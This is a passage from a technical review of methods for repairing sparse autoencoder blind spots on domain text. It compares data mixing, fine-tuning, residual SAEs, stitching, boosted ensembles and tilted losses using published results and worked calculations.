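| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Making general text 10% of the mix removes 19% of the forgetting and barely increases error on the domain. A 1% share has almost no effect on this feature, but it helps much more with a feature that fires mainly on general text. If a feature fires 100 times as often on general text as on the domain, a 1% share gives the two kinds of text about equal weight, and the added error on general text drops to about 0.25. Small shares should therefore preserve concepts that are rare in the domain but do little for concepts that are common in both.

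This matters because the best-known figure for mixing is 1%. Bethune and colleagues ran 1,500 fine-tunes of language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, varying the domain, the amount of domain text and the general share, which went up to 5%. They summarise the rise in general loss as

A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct domain tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted for each domain. Mixing thus acts as if the model were larger. For arXiv papers, where B is 544 and α is 0.74, a share of 1% is equivalent to having 6.4 times as many parameters, which divides the first term by about 4. For legal texts it divides the term by 2.7, and for a set of mathematics exercises by about 28. A little general text sometimes even lowered the loss on new domain text, because it reduced overfitting.

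There are two good reasons not to apply the 1% figure to SAEs. The first is capacity, which is how Bethune and colleagues explain their result. A large model can learn a new task while keeping most of its existing abilities, but a small one learns the task at their expense. SAEs have limited capacity too, because they can use only a few dozen features on each token, and features already compete for places in the dictionary. The second is the amount of training data. Bethune and colleagues used domain sets of at most 30 million tokens, and forgetting increased with the number of tokens. Koriagin and colleagues trained their SAEs on over thirty times as many.

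Even in language models, the share of general text can be too small. *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) reports weaker protection against forgetting when general text fell below about 1% of the training data for most domains, although models still forgot less than with plain fine-tuning. In its larger mixtures, randomly chosen general sentences protected about as well on average as sentences selected to cover the vocabulary. Selection helped when the mixture was very small and the sentences were chosen for a known test text. For an SAE, random passages from the original web corpus are therefore a reasonable first choice.

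Direct tests on SAEs are scarce. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE with several data mixtures and training lengths, then plotted EV on general web text against EV on UN debates. Their own method, a residual SAE, needs no general text and came closer than these fine-tunes to the corner of the plot where EV is high on both. It reaches an EV of 0.774 on UN debates with no loss on general text, while fine-tuning without any mixing reaches 0.850 on UN debates. Someone who cares mostly about the domain and can tolerate a modest loss elsewhere might still prefer a mixture, but the paper doesn't recommend how much general text to include.

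In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an October 2024 note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used a data mixture for a different purpose. They trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They included much more synthetic biology text than usual in the SAE training data, and trained one SAE on a mix that was 90% biology.

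On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, the classifier built on that dictionary had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. So a dictionary trained mostly on one domain can produce features that still work on text in an unfamiliar language or format. But the oversampling improved results on every test set except the human-written one. The researchers call these results preliminary and suspect that taking maximum activations over a whole prompt may overfit to synthetic data. The synthetic training text would also help only on synthetic tests if the SAE had learned the generator's style along with the biology. The note measures classification but not reconstruction of general text, so it can't show how much the 90% domain share worsened that reconstruction.

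It also differs in timing, since the domain text was part of the SAE's training mix and not added in a later correction. For language models, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that this order is better, because models that saw a small fraction of domain data during pretraining needed less aggressive fine-tuning later and kept more of their general ability. The same may hold for SAEs, which would then learn their features from both kinds of text together. This only helps someone who is already planning to train a general SAE and knows which domains will matter.

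### Choosing a share

A natural starting point is to match the training mix to the text the SAE will read later. If 20% of that text will come from the domain, training on a mix with 20% domain text minimises the average loss expected in later use. There are reasons to use a higher share. The general SAE has already trained on web pages, and a short run with little domain text may end before it has learned much about the domain. A feature that fires on one in 1,000 domain tokens fires on only one in 5,000 tokens of the 20% mix. Users who repair a blind spot also usually care more about an error there than about an equal error on general text.

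Choosing the share of general text with a small sweep is safer than following any rule. One could try shares of 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%, keeping the number of domain tokens the same in every run. If the total number of tokens were fixed instead, a higher general share would also mean less training on the domain, and one could not separate the two effects. A further run on general text alone shows how much the SAE gains from training longer. All runs should have about the same L0 on both test sets, which may require adjusting the thresholds after training.

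Choosing a run then requires deciding in advance how much loss of general EV is acceptable. For example, a team might accept a fall of 0.01 and take the run with the best domain EV within that limit. If every run with a useful domain gain exceeds the limit, the dictionary is probably too small for both kinds of text, and changing the mixture further won't help much.

Explained variance (EV) shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a mixture. Gupte and colleagues found that single features were less useful after fine-tuning on Pythia-160M, although all the features together predicted labelled concepts about as well as in a control. They found no consistent loss of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on two different mixtures could therefore have the same EV but differ in how easy their features are to use. A quick sparse probing test on both domain and general concepts would reveal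 such a difference.

### A dictionary for one domain only

Someone who studies only medical text has no reason to mix web pages into the training data. O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should prefer SAEs specialised to one domain over ever larger general ones. They trained their medical SAEs from scratch on 49 million tokens, with widths from 16,384 to about a million features.

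These SAEs reconstructed medical text better than Gemma Scope and also learned different kinds of features. The researchers' examples include features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope on similar text include features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The Gemma Scope features were no less clear, since descriptions of them predicted their activations with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.99, but they were less informative about medicine.

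It is uncertain how much of the gain in reconstruction would carry over to other medical text. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put all the examples into a uniform format so that the SAE would need fewer features for layout. Some of the gain may arise because this SAE was trained on exam questions in that format and Gemma Scope was not. Patient records or conversations with a doctor would be a harder test.

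Dugan and colleagues offer better evidence that a dictionary adapted to one task can generalise to new documents. They trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise AI-written text, using documents from a shared task called COLING, then tested them on text from other sources. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each classifier detected while wrongly flagging 5% of human-written texts. "Well-described features" are those whose automatic description predicted their activations with a score of at least 0.7.

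| Test set | All features, general SAE | All features, fine-tuned SAE | Well-described features, general SAE | Well-described features, fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, second development set | 90.4 | 91.2 | 80.5 | 92.3 |
| COLING, test set | 81.8 | 89.1 | 61.3 | 89.2 |
| RAID | 86.4 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |

With all features available, fine-tuning helped clearly on one set and made little difference on the other two. With only the well-described features, it helped on all three. As in the chat experiments, fine-tuning seems to have helped most with the features a person can interpret. The researchers scored the descriptions on the same corpus they used for fine-tuning, which may favour the fine-tuned SAE, but the test documents came from elsewhere. The comparison doesn't include an SAE given the same amount of further training on general text, so it doesn't isolate the effect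 of the domain.

Public SAEs often come with descriptions of their features, but after full fine-tuning a feature may no longer match its description. Anyone who relies on these descriptions has to generate them again, or at least check the features whose directions changed most.

Forgetting may still matter when the domain seems fixed. People who monitor a medical chatbot are often looking for conversations that depart from ordinary medicine, such as a request for a poison phrased as a question about dosage, or a jailbreak copied from a web forum. A dictionary trained only on exam questions could reconstruct those passages badly. Running the general SAE alongside the medical one takes little extra compute and can help detect them. Where the general SAE has the lower error, the text is probably outside the domain and the medical features are less reliable.

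## Training new features on the remaining error

Full fine-tuning changes features the SAE still needs to reconstruct general text. The alternative is to freeze the general SAE and add new features alongside it. Koriagin and colleagues train these features on the general SAE's reconstruction error, a method they call SAE Boost.

### How a residual SAE works

The general SAE turns each activation x into a reconstruction x̂, and its weights stay fixed. On domain text it leaves the error

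e = x − x̂

A second and much smaller SAE reads the same activation x but learns to output e:

ê = Σ gⱼ rⱼ

Here gⱼ is the activation of new feature j and rⱼ is its direction. Training minimises ‖e − ê‖² plus the usual sparsity term, and the repaired reconstruction is x̂ + ê. For example, if x is (10, 6) and the general SAE returns (9, 2), the error is (1, 4), with a squared length of 17. If the residual SAE then outputs (0, 3), the remaining error is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2.

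Because both SAEs take x as input, they can run in parallel and act as one larger dictionary. The old features keep their directions, activations and any descriptions people have written for them. Switching off the new features restores the general SAE exactly.

Training on the error also favors rarer new features. The general SAE has already removed most of the error that common features can remove, so a new feature for verbs, for example, would reduce it little further. O'Neill and colleagues found extra linear error in general SAEs on medical text, which suggests that there is something left to learn.

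Koriagin and colleagues omit the decoder bias (the constant vector b) from the residual SAE so that it contributes only when one of its features fires. Suppose the general SAE's errors on Russian text have an average m. A bias equal to m would help on Russian, but it would also shift the reconstruction of every English token. If the errors on English average zero, this shift raises the mean squared error on English by ‖m‖². Without a bias, the residual SAE can still correct the average error, but it needs a feature that fires on nearly every Russian token and rarely on English ones.

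They add 1,024 features and train with BatchTopK at k = 5, so five new features are active on an average domain token.

A feature trained on the remaining error learns a correction to a particular SAE, so its direction can differ from the one the language model uses for the concept. This matters to anyone who wants to interpret or edit the feature. Suppose a concept adds 10 units along a direction v. A broad old feature already supplies 4 of them, and an unsuitable old feature adds 2 units along another direction u. The best correction is then 6v − 2u. The new feature may fire on exactly the right tokens, but its direction is not v, and it would be the wrong correction if used with a different general SAE.

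### Gains by domain and language

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on their own SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B and on a public one from Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Language model | EV | Spliced loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 56 → 61 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 | 55 → 60 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 47 → 52 |
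| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 | 52 → 57 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 57 → 62 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 | 54 → 59 |

The largest improvement is on Russian text in Qwen. The spliced loss falls by 2.66, so the probability of the correct next token rises about 14-fold in the geometric mean. The same repair helps much less on Llama because Llama Scope already reconstructed Russian fairly well. The size of a blind spot depends on the SAE and the language model as well as the text. The paper doesn't give the models' losses without an SAE on these domains, so it is unclear how much of the damage remains after the repair.

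The repair hardly changes EV on general text. On Qwen, this EV was 0.719 before the repair and between 0.717 and 0.719 afterwards across the three domains. On Llama, it was 0.672 before and between 0.671 and 0.676 afterwards. Full fine-tuning on the same domains had lowered it by 20 to 27 points on Qwen. Because the repair lowers it so little, even the team whose chatbot discusses chemistry in 5% of conversations can benefit. Using the lower figure of 0.717, the break-even share for the chemistry repair is 0.002 / (0.145 + 0.002), or about 1.4%, compared with 50% for full fine-tuning.

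For Qwen, Koriagin and colleagues also trained a separate residual SAE for each of seven languages. L0 rose by 5 every time.

| Language | EV before | EV after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | 0.347 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.270 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 | 0.238 |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 | 0.203 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 | 0.199 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 | 0.174 |
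| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 | 0.176 |

The worse the general SAE did on a language, the more the repair helped. It narrowed the spread across the seven languages from 22 points to 5, and all of them ended up close to the 0.719 of English web text.

It is surprising that 1,024 features achieve this, since no language has so few words. Some of the gain may come from correcting a constant shift. Text in one language could move all activations in a common direction that the English SAE never learned, and one or two features would be enough to restore it. A simple test would be to add the average error on the domain to every reconstruction of domain text, with no new features, and measure how much EV rises. If this vector alone accounted for most of the gain on Japanese, the new features would have captured much less about Japanese than a reader would infer from the table.

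### How much five extra features explain

Every repaired SAE in these tests uses about five more features per token than the SAE it is compared with, so part of the gain might come from using more features per token rather than from training on the domain. Koriagin and colleagues varied k for the UN debates, which helps to judge whether it does.

| k of the residual SAE | EV on UN debates | L0 on UN debates | EV on general text | L0 on general text |
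|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual SAE | 0.693 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 66 | 0.719 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 76 | 0.719 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 106 | 0.721 | 72 |

The first five active features add 8.1 points, and the next five add only 0.7. If the extra budget were the main cause, the second five would probably add more. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because any new dictionary would use its first few features on the largest errors.

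A proper control would be a second residual SAE with the same 1,024 features and k = 5, trained on the general SAE's errors on *web* text. Its gain on UN debates would show how much the extra features help without domain data. The paper includes neither this control nor a general SAE trained with a k of about 55. I would not expect either to come near the 27 points on Russian, but I am less sure about the 8 points on UN debates.

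The number of features also affects the comparison with full fine-tuning, but in the opposite direction. On the UN debates, the residual SAE with k = 50 brings the total to 106 features and reaches only 0.798, while full fine-tuning reaches 0.850 with 50. At the standard k = 5, the residual SAE achieves about 52% of the EV gain of full fine-tuning on UN debates, 55% on chemistry and 72% on Russian.

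The frozen dictionary probably limits this method. On a Russian token, the general SAE still activates more than fifty features that it learned for English pages, and the new features serve partly to cancel the unsuitable ones. Full fine-tuning can replace them. The number of new features could also be a limit, but the experiments vary only how many are active, so they can't separate the two explanations. On these figures, full fine-tuning is clearly better when general text doesn't matter.

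### Extended dictionaries and stitching

A residual SAE isn't the only way to add features to a frozen dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues compared it with an extended dictionary, in which the 1,024 new features belong to the old SAE and only they receive training. The difference is smaller than it sounds. With the old part frozen, the squared error of the extended dictionary is

‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖² = ‖e − ê‖²

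which is exactly the residual SAE's objective. The two methods differ in how features become active. The residual SAE has a separate budget of five, while a BatchTopK encoder that covers the whole extended dictionary ranks old and new features together. A new feature can then push an old one out of the reconstruction, and x̂ is no longer fixed. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that this competition explains why the extended dictionary lost some accuracy on general text.

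The third method, stitching, moves features from one SAE into another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) introduced it to compare SAEs of different widths. Adding a wide SAE's features to a narrow one, or swapping them in, showed that some were only finer versions of features the narrow SAE already had, while others carried information it lacked. Koriagin and colleagues adapted stitching to domains. After full fine-tuning, they copied the 1,024 features that had changed most back into the general SAE.

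| Measure | Residual SAE | Extended dictionary | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV (L0) on UN debates | 0.774 (61) | 0.774 (64) | 0.703 (57) |
| EV (L0) on chemistry | 0.716 (52) | 0.726 (56) | 0.590 (49) |
| EV (L0) on Russian | 0.725 (62) | 0.741 (71) | 0.505 (60) |
| General EV after the UN repair | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| General EV after the chemistry repair | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
| General EV after the Russian repair | 0.719 | 0.708 | 0.702 |

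The extended dictionary fits chemistry and Russian slightly better, but it uses 4 and 9 more features per token, respectively. In the experiment with different values of k, using 15 more features improved the fit on UN debates by 1.4 points, so the extra features could account for much of the extended dictionary's lead. At equal L0, the two methods might well perform equally on the domain. The loss of 0.3 to 1.1 points on general text is the better argument for a separate budget, though the loss is small.

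The extended dictionary's figures for UN debates come from a version whose new features started from random directions. Starting them from the features most active on the domain gave 0.770, compared with 0.774 for random directions, so reusing old directions did not help.

Stitching does much worse. Koriagin and colleagues suggest this is because the features that change most during fine-tuning still carry much of their former, general meaning. Another likely cause is that full fine-tuning adapts thousands of features and the constant vector b to one another, so moving only 1,024 features back into the original SAE separates them from the changes they depended on. This problem would not apply in the same way to stitching as originally proposed, which takes features from a wider SAE. If a wider public SAE reconstructs the blind spot well, copying the features that only it has into the narrow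 SAE could repair the blind spot without training, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

### Firing where nothing needs repair

The residual SAE is not trained on general text, and its loss has no term that would keep it from activating on, for example, an English news article. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE is harmless on general text, and this has to be checked. On Qwen, it was still harmless after a billion tokens, when L0 on general text had risen by at most one feature.

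Koriagin and colleagues report that earlier in training, at fewer than 100 million tokens, residual SAEs can lower general EV by up to 31%. The paper states its other changes relative to the starting value. If this one is also relative, EV falls from 0.719 to about 0.50. An undertrained residual SAE could therefore lower general EV about as much as full fine-tuning, the method it is meant to replace, which left EV at 0.515 after training on UN debates.

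The paper is less clear about how many tokens are enough, because it gives three thresholds. It associates the damage with fewer than 100 million tokens and reports minimal interference beyond 200 million, but the caption to its training curves gives more than 50 million as sufficient. The curves cover one domain and one model, so none of these numbers is a reliable guide for others. Tracking general EV during the run is safer than relying on a token count. The paper warns against stopping when the domain score alone looks good, since that score can rise while the new features still fire in the wrong places.

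This much text can be hard to find for small blind spots. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 14 million tokens for physics and 8 million for biographies, both well under even the lowest threshold. A smaller set of new features might converge on less text. Another option is to add general text to the residual SAE's training data, with the general SAE's error on that text as the target. Training would then penalize the new features for firing wrongly there. No published test of SAE Boost has included either option, and the second requires general data, which SAE Boost otherwise doesn't need.

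The damage, if it appears, is reversible. Where a simple rule can identify text from the domain, the user can add the correction only on that text.

### Several repairs at once

If an SAE reconstructs three domains poorly, one can train a residual SAE for each and add all their outputs to the original reconstruction, x̂. Koriagin and colleagues did this on Qwen for chemistry, Russian and UN debates, and compared it with the other two methods applied to all three domains.

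| EV (L0) on | One residual SAE | Three residual SAEs | Extended for three domains | Stitched for three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.774 (61) | 0.770 (62) | 0.760 (67) | 0.670 (59) |
| Chemistry | 0.716 (52) | 0.711 (54) | 0.712 (61) | 0.510 (51) |
| Russian | 0.725 (62) | 0.714 (66) | 0.720 (81) | 0.503 (62) |

Each domain loses about a point or less when the other two corrections are added. Stitching for three domains leaves UN debates and chemistry worse than with no repair.

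On general text, the three residual SAEs together lower EV from 0.719 to between 0.712 and 0.715. The paper reports this combination once for each domain, and the model and the general text should be the same each time. The spread of 0.003 therefore suggests how much these figures vary for reasons unrelated to the method, so a difference of that size between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

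The result may depend on the three domains having little in common. Each residual SAE learns to predict the whole error on its own, without knowing that others will be added. If two of them recognise the same token and each outputs a share a of the true error e, the squared error that remains is

(1 − 2a)² ‖e‖²

Overlapping corrections do the most harm when each one is good on its own. With a = 0.8, one residual SAE leaves 4% of the squared error, and two leave 36%. Three leave (1 − 2.4)², or 196%, almost twice the error of the unrepaired SAE.

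Chemistry and Russian web pages rarely overlap, but chemistry and pharmacology would, and Portuguese and Italian might. In a two-dimensional map of feature directions from the seven languages and other domains, Koriagin and colleagues found that related languages lie next to each other. This hints that residual SAEs for related languages learn similar corrections, though such maps distort distances. For overlapping domains, it would be safer to train the residual SAEs in sequence, with each predicting the error that the earlier ones leave, or to train a single residual SAE on all the text together. Sequential training prevents double counting only on text that the later SAE sees, so that SAE's training data should include some text from the earlier domains.

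### Rare features instead of lower loss

*Domain specific SAEs*, an informal comparison posted on LessWrong in 2024, tested nearly the same method and reported less favourable reconstruction results. It used a general SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2B and collections of textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens each. For each subject, the researcher fine-tuned the general SAE, trained a smaller SAE from scratch, and trained a smaller residual SAE on the general SAE's errors. Both smaller SAEs had an eighth as many features as the general one.

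Each repair was scored by the share of the general SAE's added loss that it removed. If the model's loss is 2.0 on its own, 3.0 with the general SAE and 2.4 with the repaired SAE, then the repair has removed 60% of the added loss. (The formula printed in the post is labelled as the fraction of loss recovered, but it gives 0.4 here, which is the share that *remains*.) When the share removed was plotted against L0, with L0 counted over both parts of the repaired dictionary, fine-tuning and the small SAE trained from scratch did marginally better than the residual SAE.

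Plotting the results against L0 makes this comparison fairer than the one between SAE Boost and its baseline, so the small margin is notable, given that full fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points of EV in the Qwen experiments. The amount of training may explain the difference. After a few million tokens, the fine-tuned SAE's encoder had barely changed and its features fired about as often on web text as before, whereas fine-tuning on a billion tokens can rebuild much of the dictionary.

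Residual training produced features that the general SAE did not have. In the textbook experiments, the fine-tuned SAE's features had almost the same top examples as the originals, so a reader would have described them the same way. Fine-tuning made all the general features slightly better suited to physics but turned none of them into a feature for a physics concept. The residual SAE's features were less similar to any existing feature, and they typically appeared much less often on web text than those of either alternative.

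Rarity alone doesn't make a feature useful, because a feature that fires only on a textbook's exercise numbering would also be rare. The researcher and a colleague therefore scored 100 features from the residual SAE and 100 from the one trained from scratch on college mathematics, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated how specific each feature was to the subject on a scale from 0 to 2. The residual SAE's features scored higher on average, and the results for biology were similar. The better features included one for the base case of a proof by induction and one for associativity. The associativity feature never fired on the web text used for comparison.

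The test covered one model, a few subjects and two raters, and the researcher calls the claims tentative. The post also doesn't report how the residual SAEs affected general text. They were trained on at most 10 million tokens, which would put them in the range where Koriagin and colleagues found serious interference. Their features rarely fire on web text, which suggests that any damage wasn't severe, but a rare feature could still do some damage if it fires strongly in the wrong place.

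Koriagin and colleagues found that SAE Boost's features were less similar to existing ones than those of the extended dictionary or of stitching, which agrees with the textbook experiments. These results suggest that fine-tuning is the stronger candidate when the aim is a low error on the domain, and that residual training is better when someone needs to see concepts the general dictionary lacks.

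Papers on this topic use the same terms for different methods. *Domain specific SAEs* uses "SSAE" (specialized SAE) for a small SAE trained on a general one's errors. Muhamed and colleagues use the same term for a general SAE with all weights fine-tuned on retrieved text. A claim that "SSAEs" forget general text, or find rarer features, may therefore be true of only one kind. "Residual SAE" is also ambiguous, since many researchers use it for any SAE that reads the residual stream.

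### More than one round of correction

Another SAE can learn to predict the error that a residual SAE leaves. Statisticians call this boosting. Gadgil, Lin and Lee apply it to SAEs over eight rounds in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), and point out that SAE Boost makes only one correction.

Their version differs in one more respect. Each SAE reads the error left by its predecessors, not the original activation:

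e₁ = x, and eⱼ₊₁ = eⱼ − SAEⱼ(eⱼ)

The ensemble's reconstruction is the sum of all eight outputs. The SAEs have to run one after another because each needs the previous one's result.

For repairing an SAE on a specific domain, using the error as the residual SAE's input has a possible advantage that neither paper tests. Where the general SAE reconstructs a token almost perfectly, the error is close to zero, so the residual SAE has little to encode. A residual SAE that reads x instead has to learn which activations need no correction. However, x may identify a concept more clearly than the error does, because the error contains only what the general SAE missed.

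Gadgil and colleagues trained their SAEs on 800 million tokens of the Pile. They compared the ensembles with expanded SAEs, which are single SAEs with as many features as the eight SAEs in an ensemble combined and about the same L0. This comparison controls for budget, which the domain experiments don't do, but it uses only SAEs trained on general text.

| Language model | EV, one ordinary SAE | EV, expanded SAE | EV, eight boosted SAEs |
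|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.995 |

Boosting beats the expanded SAE on all three models, so training in stages gives a benefit that adding features alone does not. On Gemma, the mean squared error was 47 for the boosted ensemble and 472 for the expanded SAE.

These scores are less impressive than they look because so many features are active. Each SAE for Pythia-160M keeps 128 features active, so eight of them can use 1,024 on a single token, while the activation has only 768 numbers. A near-perfect reconstruction with that many features hardly simplifies the activation, and the comparison provides little evidence about a repair that adds five features. Gadgil and colleagues argue that total L0 is a poor guide to interpretability for ensembles, because automatic descriptions of the features scored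 as well as or better than those for the ordinary SAE. That resolves the concern about individual features, but clear features help little when a person has to read a thousand of them for every token.

SAEs trained later in the sequence tended to learn narrower features, which fits the textbook experiments. On Pythia-160M, one feature from the first SAE responded to programming vocabulary in general, while one from the last responded to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Narrower features may be a drawback for someone looking for a broad concept. When a classifier could use only the single best feature, the boosted ensemble for Pythia-70M was slightly better than the ordinary SAE at recognising sentiment and news topics, but worse at telling programming languages or European languages apart.

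Boosted features also recurred more reliably than the expanded SAE's. Across five training runs on Gemma, a boosted feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 to its closest match in another run. The average was about the same for the ordinary SAE but only 0.27 for the expanded SAE. If this carried over to domain text, features from a residual SAE would be more likely to reappear after retraining than those gained by widening the dictionary. However, training the Gemma ensemble on one GPU took a little over five days, compared with two and a half days for the expanded SAE and eleven hours for the ordinary SAE.

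However, further rounds on general text are unlikely to remove a blind spot. Gadgil and colleagues can bound the ensemble's error on a new activation only by assuming that it behaves much like the training activations, and they note that this assumption can fail when the new activation is very different. Russian text is such a case for an SAE trained on English. Later SAEs would keep refining the reconstruction of English, because they are trained on errors from English text. A second round is more promising on the domain itself, where SAE Boost leaves between a quarter and a third of the variance unexplained. One could test whether it helps by comparing two small residual SAEs trained in sequence with a single one that has the same combined number of features and the same combined L0.

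## Giving hard examples more weight

A residual SAE preserves the old features, but like the other repairs, it is usually trained to minimize the average loss over its training text, so it can still do poorly on whatever is rare in that text. Reweighting makes hard examples count for more in training without changing the text.

### How the tilted loss works

Muhamed and colleagues tried this with a tilted loss. For a batch of N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N, it equals

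(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ) )

As the tilt t approaches 0, the expression becomes the ordinary average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss in the batch. Each Lᵢ is the SAE's usual loss on one token, which is the squared error plus the sparsity penalty. A token can therefore count as hard because it activates many features strongly, even if the SAE reconstructs it well.

The gradient shows what the formula does in training. Write S for the average of the exponentials. The gradient of (1/t) log S is ∇S / (tS), and ∇S is the average of t exp(t Lᵢ) ∇Lᵢ. The factors t and 1/N cancel, which leaves

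Σ wᵢ ∇Lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(t Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t Lⱼ)

Each step follows a weighted average of the tokens' gradients, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a batch has four tokens with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5.

| Tilt t | Weight of the hard token | Weight of each easy token | Tilted loss | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 9.6% | 2.91 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.7% | 3.67 | 1.1 |
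| 10 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |

The last column is 1/Σwᵢ², which equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when a single token has all the weight. It is worth recording during training because it shows how much of each batch the SAE is still learning from.

The ratio between two tokens' weights is exp(t(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)), so it depends only on t and the difference between their losses. The effect of a given t therefore depends on the scale of the losses. Making the activations ten times as long multiplies the squared errors by 100, so t must be 100 times smaller to have the same effect.

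Muhamed and colleagues used very large tilts of 500 and one billion. With t = 500 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the worst token gets more than half the weight if its loss exceeds every other token's by 0.017. If the losses are spread more widely than that, a 1,000-step fine-tune learns mainly from about 1,000 of the 4.1 million tokens it processes.

The loss is also computed on one batch at a time, which limits how much tilting can help with very rare text. In ordinary training, each token contributes 1/4,096 of a step, while under an extreme tilt, the worst token in a batch contributes nearly the whole step. But a token that occurs once in a million appears only about four times in the 4.1 million tokens of a thousand-step run, so it would dominate at most about four steps. Tilting therefore works better after a search has made the rare text more common.

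### Two small tests from 2024

Muhamed and colleagues first trained two SAEs from scratch on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. Each SAE had 64 features and reconstructed the output of the seventh of the model's eight layers. One minimised the average loss and the other minimised a tilted loss with t = 10⁹, in batches of 64.

On 5 million test tokens, the tilted SAE had a lower maximum error but a slightly higher average error than an SAE trained on the average loss. Its errors on rare tokens were also lower and less variable. The formula predicts this result, which is the most direct evidence that tilting can help an SAE reconstruct rare tokens.

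The tilted SAE's feature directions also spread out more than the ordinary one's. It took 40 principal components to account for the variation among them, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE. The researchers interpret this as wider coverage of concepts, but it's weak evidence for that, since 64 random directions would also be widely spread and would represent nothing in particular.

Descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that tilting made some features broader and others narrower. One feature responded to children's stories in general, and another only to the word "an" when it introduced something new. Both SAEs had about 16 features active per token, a quarter of the dictionary, so neither was very sparse. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for a dictionary of realistic size.

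The second test returned to the physics experiment and compared tilted with ordinary fine-tuning on the same retrieved text.

To measure coverage of rare tokens, the researchers again counted the tokens that the features' directions promote most. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens after tilted fine-tuning. But the researchers scaled each SAE's curve to end at 100%, so the curves show how coverage is distributed but not how many tokens are covered. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning covered 900 common and 100 rare tokens, and tilted fine-tuning covered 400 common and 80 rare ones, the rare share would rise from 10% to 17% even though the tilted SAE covered fewer rare tokens.

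With tilted training, the spliced model's perplexity was about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning when L0 was between 85 and 100, and worse outside that range. On toxic text, the range was 100 to 140. Both ranges are narrow, given that the researchers compared their search methods over an L0 of 60 to 140. At very low or high L0, tilted training led to higher average loss or many inactive features. Raising the sparsity penalty during training when L0 was too high, and lowering it when L0 was too low, helped keep L0 on target and prevented the inactive features at low L0.

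Muhamed and colleagues also warn of numerical instability and slow convergence at high tilts. With t = 500, a loss of just 0.2 requires computing exp(100), which is too large for single-precision arithmetic. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest loss in the batch from every loss before exponentiating, which avoids the overflow and leaves the weights unchanged. Slow convergence is harder to avoid, because it probably comes from steps that depend on very few tokens.

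The clearest gain was in automated interpretability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature from its ten strongest examples, then used the description to predict which of ten new passages would activate the feature. Its predictions were more accurate for the tilted SAE's features than for those of the SAE with ordinary fine-tuning or the control fine-tuned on general web text.

The published examples make this result less encouraging for finding rare concepts. Of the first ten or so features in each dictionary, the paper describes those that were active on physics papers, which number six for the general SAE, seven after ordinary fine-tuning and four after tilted fine-tuning with t = 500. Those four respond to the digit 0 in citations, mathematical notation, punctuation in formulas, and commas between clauses. These patterns are easy to describe because they are common. The paper suggests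 that the silent features may represent rare concepts missing from the test text, but some may have stopped working.

The same paper gives a formal argument that tilted features should be more interpretable. It treats features as easier to interpret when recording which ones are active takes fewer bits. Recording a feature that fires with probability p takes H(p) bits per data point, where H is the entropy. In the paper's example, tilting raises p from 0.10 to 0.12 on 900 common points and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on 100 rare ones.

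The paper computes that tilting saves 25.2 bits per feature, but it puts the rise from H(0.10) to H(0.12) at 0.031 bits when the correct value is 0.060. With the correct value, the common points take 54.3 more bits and the rare ones take 53.1 fewer, so the tilted record is about 1.2 bits longer. Other numbers could still favour tilting. However, the paper only assumes that tilting makes features fire much less often on rare points, and an experiment would have to establish this.

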